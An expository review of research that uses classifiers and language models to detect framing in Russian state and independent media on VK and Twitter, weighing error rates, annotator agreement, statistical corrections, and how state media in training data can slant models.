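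Most frames have no official list of prohibited words, so Park and colleagues trained a classifier to look for subtler ones. They trained it on a newer version of the Media Frames Corpus, which adds articles on the death penalty and gun control, and used about 105,000 sentences whose frames at least two annotators had agreed on. They built the classifier on XLM-R, a language model trained on text in many languages, so it could use more of a sentence's context than the word lists of the 2018 study.

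The classifier's macro-F1 was 67.5 out of 100 on new sentences about the five American topics it had been trained on. When the researchers left one topic out of the training data and tested the classifier on that topic, the score fell to between 50.4 and 52.7. It was 33.5 on VoynaSlov posts machine-translated into English. About half of the total drop therefore appeared when only the American policy topic changed, while the language, country and type of text stayed the same.

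Translation was probably not the main problem. The native Russian speaker who labelled the test sentences rated 59 of the 103 translations good, 43 acceptable and one bad.

The test was small, with 103 sentences from 49 posts, all labelled by one person. Five of the 15 frames never appeared in those labels. The score of 33.5 is the average for the other ten, whose scores ranged from zero for Capacity and Resources to 62.9 for Health and Safety.

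The team nevertheless applied the classifier to the whole collection and used regressions to see which frames went with each type of outlet and each platform. Their main findings concern seven frames:

| Frame | More common among or on | Labelled test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and Punishment | Independent outlets; VK | 12 | 60.0 |
| Legality | Independent outlets | 9 | 16.7 |
| Morality | Independent outlets | 0 | not measured |
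| Fairness and Equality | Independent outlets | 0 | not measured |
| Public Sentiment | Independent outlets | 0 | not measured |
| Security and Defense | Twitter | 11 | 54.6 |
| External Regulation and Reputation | Twitter | 9 | 33.3 |

Every coefficient larger than 0.5 was statistically significant (p < 0.01). A coefficient of 0.5 means that the odds of a post having the frame are about 1.65 times as high in one group as in the other. But the regressions treat the classifier's labels as correct, and its mistakes could easily produce a difference this large. Suppose that 5% of posts in both groups really use the Legality frame and the classifier finds half of them, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the remaining state-affiliated posts and 6% of the remaining independent ones, because independent outlets mention courts more often. The classifier would then assign the frame to 4.4% of state-affiliated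 posts and 8.2% of independent posts. The resulting coefficient would be about 0.66, and highly significant with hundreds of thousands of posts, even though the true difference is zero.

The "foreign agent" notice could cause such an error. The classifier labelled each sentence separately, and the team gave each post the most common label among its sentences, breaking ties at random. If a post had one sentence of news and one of legal notice, the notice would determine the post's frame half the time. The researchers do not mention removing these notices.

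The finding about Crime and Punishment is more credible, since the classifier detected that frame reasonably well. Park and colleagues suggest that independent outlets may have been pointing to crimes by the Russian military. But most of the independent posts on VK predate the invasion, and the topic models showed that many were about Navalny, detained protesters and criminal sentences. The frame may largely reflect coverage of arrests and trials inside Russia.

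Most frames were more common on VK, perhaps because its posts can be longer than tweets. The two exceptions, Security and Defense and External Regulation and Reputation, concern relations with other countries. The researchers took this as support for their idea that Russian media use Twitter to reach foreigners and VK to reach Russians. That is plausible, particularly as Russia blocked Twitter after the invasion. However, about two thirds of the outlets' tweets date from after the invasion, compared with a fifth of their VK posts, so security would be a more common subject on Twitter anyway. The regressions include the date, which should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

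Park and colleagues also noticed that state-affiliated outlets became much more active on Twitter during the war, and inferred that these outlets were shifting their efforts towards a global audience. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, however, found in its *Virtual Manipulation Brief* (2022) that sanctions had hindered Kremlin messaging on Western platforms and that many propagandists had turned to Telegram, VK and the Russian video site RuTube to reach people in Russia.

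Even a perfect classifier might not have revealed much, because the frames were designed for American policy debates. Park and colleagues admit that they chose the frames that were easiest to apply, and that other categories might have been more relevant. Their own test supports this doubt, since the annotator labeled 30 of the 103 sentences "Other", making it the most common label.

Categories designed for the conflict can be more informative. *Propaganda on Telegram*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, examined more than 500,000 posts that 117 pro-war channels published in the six months after the Anchorage summit of August 2025. Large news channels often portrayed the West as illegitimate, independent commentators favoured moral and conspiratorial arguments, and military bloggers often wrote in terms of enemies. Comparing state-affiliated with independent outlets would miss these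 differences, since all the channels supported the war.

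## What automated detection can and cannot show

An outlet can frame every story to suit the government without persuading anyone, so Park and colleagues also examined how VK users responded to posts. Posts by state-affiliated outlets averaged about 18,000 views, compared with 10,000 for posts by independent outlets.

### Likes, reposts and comments

The researchers used regressions to find out which features of a post went with more views, likes and reposts. They also calculated an engagement rate, the sum of a post's likes, reposts and comments divided by its views. The features were the frames from their classifier, the type of outlet, and whether the post had an image, a video or a link. These had the largest coefficients:

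| Outcome | Strongest predictors |
|---|---|
| Views | Video (0.24), image (0.20), Public Sentiment (0.13) |
| Likes | Video (0.56), Public Sentiment (0.35), Morality (0.27) |
| Reposts | Policy (0.40), video (0.37), Morality (0.28) |
| Engagement rate | Public Sentiment (0.31), video (0.23), Morality (0.17) |

The regressions used the logarithms of views, likes and reposts, so those coefficients can be converted to percentages, but the engagement rate is on a different scale. Assuming natural logarithms, posts with a video had about 27% more views and 75% more likes than otherwise similar posts.

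The result for video is easy to believe, because a program can tell without error whether a post contains a video. The results for frames are less certain, because they depend on a classifier that did poorly on VoynaSlov. Nobody had measured its accuracy there on Public Sentiment and Morality. Capacity and Resources was among the five strongest predictors of reposts, even though the classifier's F1 for that frame was zero. Policy was the strongest predictor, and Park and colleagues admitted that they could not work out what it captured.

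The group also applied the classifier to users' comments, which tended to share the frame of the post above them. For example, Fairness and Equality accounted for 8.7% of comments under independent outlets' posts with that frame, but only 2.0% of comments under independent outlets' posts in general. Readers may have adopted the outlet's frame, or they may just have kept to the subject. People commenting on a report about discrimination will mostly write about discrimination, whether or not the report changed their minds.

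Comments on state-affiliated posts used the Political, Public Sentiment, and Fairness and Equality frames less often, and the Economic and Quality of Life frames more often. Park and colleagues suggest that censorship may explain this. If so, the difference reflects what people felt safe writing rather than what they thought. The two groups of outlets presumably also attract different readers, who may have disagreed before reading the posts.

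If Russian officials posed as members of the public on VK, as the Zhanggong propaganda workers did in China, their comments would look like evidence of public support. Even if every commenter were genuine, totals and averages could not show whether any individual changed their mind.

### Privacy and misuse

Measuring persuasion would require following individuals over time. Park and colleagues were wary of this because the Russian state monitors social media and has arrested people for their posts. A dataset that tracked users' political opinions could also help the police. The researchers suggest linking social media activity to surveys of people who have agreed to take part. That would deal with consent, but people in an authoritarian country may not answer political questions honestly.

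They also saw that the public most needs to know about the manipulation that works, but that publishing research on it may help it spread. Propagandists are unlikely to learn anything from a study of the frames that outlets already use, but they might learn from a study of which frames persuade people.

This worry seems stronger for small groups of manipulators than for the Russian state. Any outlet can count its own views and likes, and the state can probably learn much more. The government-connected firm Gazprom took control of VK in 2021, according to *The Limits of De-politicizing—and Also of Annotation* (Gong, Hopkins and Wolken, 2026).

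### Labels, falsehood and intent

Park and colleagues concluded that big improvements in language technology had not yet produced tools that could deal with manipulation in a crisis. One reason is that detectors need labelled data, and by the time people have labelled enough posts about a new war to train one, the war may have changed. Language models already trained on huge amounts of text were only a partial remedy in 2022, because most of that text was in English and researchers could not easily tell whether a pattern came from the posts under study or from the model's training.

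Most detectors also look for false statements, which outlets often don't need in order to slant the news. Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, collected 246,229 articles about the war from 11 outlets in five countries. They found that outlets on opposing sides rarely rebutted each other but gave incompatible accounts by selecting and emphasizing different facts. For example, TASS reported that Russian forces had repelled attacks and hit enemy positions near the border with Ukraine's Sumy region, while the *Kyiv Independent* reported that Russian forces had fired on six border areas of Sumy 14 times. A program that searched for explicit contradictions would find none between these two reports.

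A text does not show why an editor published it. An *Izvestia* article about American missile defence reads the same whether the editor wanted to distract readers or simply thought it was news. Evidence of intent usually has to come from other documents, such as the leaked Zhanggong emails or the Kremlin's written instruction to avoid the word "war".

Park and colleagues nonetheless argue that computational work can do things that older methods cannot. Social scientists often read a small set of articles closely, or show invented articles to volunteers in an experiment. Neither method shows how common a practice is across a country's media, or how people respond to real news in daily life. Software can cover as many as 38 million posts, but a larger collection reduces only random error. A classifier that mislabels legal notices as news about the law will keep doing so however many posts it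 processes.

### Language models as annotators

Large language models seem to remove the need for labelled training data, because a researcher can describe a category in ordinary words and ask a model to apply it to posts about a war that has just begun. Gong and colleagues tested this on Russian news. They collected 1,623,310 VK posts by 20 outlets, including *Izvestia*, from January 2016 to October 2024. Two undergraduates labelled a sample of 1,950 posts in Russian, and three others labelled the same posts in English translation. The researchers then compared these labels with those of OpenAI's models.

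They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people read 100 posts and each mark five as bad news for the government, but only one post is on both lists. They agree about 92 posts and disagree about eight, but if each had picked five posts at random, they would have disagreed about only roughly 9.5 on average. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is 1 − 8/9.5, or about 0.16. Klaus Krippendorff, who invented the measure, considers scores above 0.8 high and scores above 0.667 good enough for tentative conclusions.

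| Does the post... | Alpha among people | Alpha among GPT annotators | F1 of GPT-o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention Putin? | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| have political content? | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| mention the Russian government? | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| contain good news for the government? | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| contain bad news for the government? | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

People agreed well only about whether a post mentioned Putin. GPT-o3-mini's F1 scores, which treat the majority of human labels as correct, ranked the categories in much the same order as human agreement did. The model found 13 of the 40 posts that people had labelled as bad news for the government, and it wrongly flagged 58 others.

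The four GPT annotators agreed with each other more than people did on every question, but this does not make them more accurate. They were GPT-4o and GPT-o3-mini, each given the posts in Russian and, separately, in English. Both models come from the same company, so they may well share blind spots and agree on the same wrong answers.

The F1 of 0.23 does not prove that the model was wrong either, because a majority vote is a poor standard of truth when people's agreement is barely above chance. GPT-o3-mini is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better on clear questions, but no model can reliably match the right answer if people can't agree on what it is.

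Gong and colleagues revised their instructions many times to improve agreement, and they deliberately defined "political" narrowly. A human-interest story about Crimea does not count, even if it promotes the state's view or draws attention away from something else. This definition is sensible for measuring political news, but it excludes much of the material a search for distraction would need. None of their labels is a frame from the Media Frames Corpus, so their scores are not comparable with Park and colleagues' macro-F1 of 33.5.

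### Recovering trends from imperfect labels

Researchers who want to know how a total changes over time can tolerate many mistakes about individual posts, provided that they know how often the mistakes occur. In its simplest form, the correction starts from this equation:

share flagged = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

For political content on VK, GPT-o3-mini's recall was 0.89 and its false-positive rate was 0.21. If it flags 40% of the posts in a month, the true share is about (0.40 − 0.21) / (0.89 − 0.21), or 28%. This calculation corrects the overall share but does not identify which posts the model misclassified.

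The method depends on error rates staying the same over time. A war that brings new euphemisms and laws could easily change them. Gong and colleagues checked that people's disagreement about political content did not steadily rise or fall, which is reassuring but does not directly test whether the model's error rates changed.

The correction is also unreliable when a label is rare. For bad news about the government, the model's recall was 0.33, its false-positive rate was 0.04, and the true share was 2.7%. If the false-positive rate rose to 0.05 while the correction still assumed 0.04, the corrected estimate would rise to about 6%. The researchers report that bad news about the government increased after the invasion, but a small change in the model's errors could produce such an increase in the estimate.

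Their result for political content is much firmer. Among hand-labelled posts, the political share rose from 47% in the three months before February 2022 to 76% in the next three, and several classifiers detected the same jump. Users also became more likely to like and comment on political posts, which before the invasion had often attracted fewer likes than other posts. This shift is a further problem for Park and colleagues' regressions, which estimated a single coefficient for each frame over the whole period from early 2021 to the first months of the war. If the invasion changed what readers engaged with, a single coefficient may not describe engagement well either before or after it.

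### Frames and persuasion techniques in Russian

Labelled Russian data is less scarce than it was in 2018. The organizers of a 2023 competition provided news articles in Russian and eight other languages for programs to label with 14 generic frames. Mohanty and colleagues have since used Microsoft's language model Phi-4 to assign nine broad frames to their war articles. These included 50,485 from *Izvestia*, which they first machine-translated into English.

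Two experts checked 200 of the articles, and the model's labels agreed with theirs almost as well as the experts' labels agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.71 on average). But these scores use PABAK, a more lenient measure than alpha. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the rate of agreement minus one, so the two imaginary readers who agreed about only one bad-news post would score 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84, which counts as near-perfect. Mohanty and colleagues chose it because they thought the usual measures understate agreement on rare labels, but PABAK overstates it, since annotators can score well on a rare frame mainly by agreeing that it is absent. On the two most common frames, Security and Politics, agreement with the model was only 0.59 and 0.43. The model was also more confident than the experts about every frame, and its confidence did not predict theirs well.

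Frames written for a particular event may be easier to interpret. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) used categories such as "foreign puppetmasters" for Russian-language Telegram posts about the bombing of the Mariupol theatre. For "civilizational framing", GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but people had given that label to only one of 125 posts (0.8%).

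Detecting persuasion techniques remains difficult even with thousands of labelled examples. *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) describes the second-place entry in a competition to find ten techniques in Ukrainian- and Russian-language Telegram posts. Its macro-F1 was 0.47, and the winner's was 0.49. The second-place system scored 0.78 on emotionally loaded language but only 0.30 on whataboutism, which answers a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults and is perhaps the closest of the ten to distraction. The organizers seem to have divided the posts into training and test sets without regard to date, so a detector trained on last month's posts and used on today's would probably do worse.

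### State media in the training data

A language model may also have learned from the propaganda that researchers want it to label. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models. Russian state outlets supplied 8.3 million pages to its English part, second only to American ones, and 6.2 million to its multilingual part, more than any other country's. Pages from the Russian outlets still made up only about 1% of all Russian-language pages.

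That figure probably understates their influence, because other sites repeat what state media publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a similar collection contained text that closely matched Chinese state-coordinated news. Only 12% of these documents came from known government or news sites. Censorship also affects text that the state did not write. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language data partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, which leaves the state's view overrepresented online.

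Waight and colleagues also showed that such text can change a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on news scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. For GPT-3.5, research assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75% of pairs. Russia was not among the 37 countries in their wider comparison, although several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia when asked in Chinese.

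There is less evidence about Russian prompts. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) prompted ChatGPT 5.2 in Russian and in Ukrainian to analyse the same English text of a 2019 statement by Ukrainian civil society groups. Prompted in Russian, it called the signatories a "quasi-elite" whose supervision replaced the people's mandate, while in Ukrainian it described them as a professional pro-Western civic elite restraining power from below. The study used one document and one conversation in each language, so chance may explain some of the difference. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (Shabat, Guy and Radinsky, 2026) compared Russian and Ukrainian sources with several models' accounts of the war. Each model had a leaning that persisted across prompts and that standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect.

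Using a local model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four models adapted for different language communities on ten disputed claims about the war. Training text, language coverage and prompt format mattered more than a model's nominal origin.

These studies examined models' answers and analyses, not how accurately the models label text. A model might repeat the Kremlin's account of the war and still correctly label "special military operation" as a euphemism. The language of the text seems to matter little for simple labels. GPT-o3-mini's F1 score for political content was 0.87 in Russian and 0.88 in translation. Slant is a greater danger for labels that require judgment, such as whether a post portrays protesters as criminals.

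If a model treats state media's wording as neutral, it will miss more frames in state-affiliated posts than in independent ones. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both groups would not remove the resulting difference. To check for this, researchers need people to label posts from before and after major events for each group of outlets. Language models have reduced the number of labels needed, but researchers still need some.
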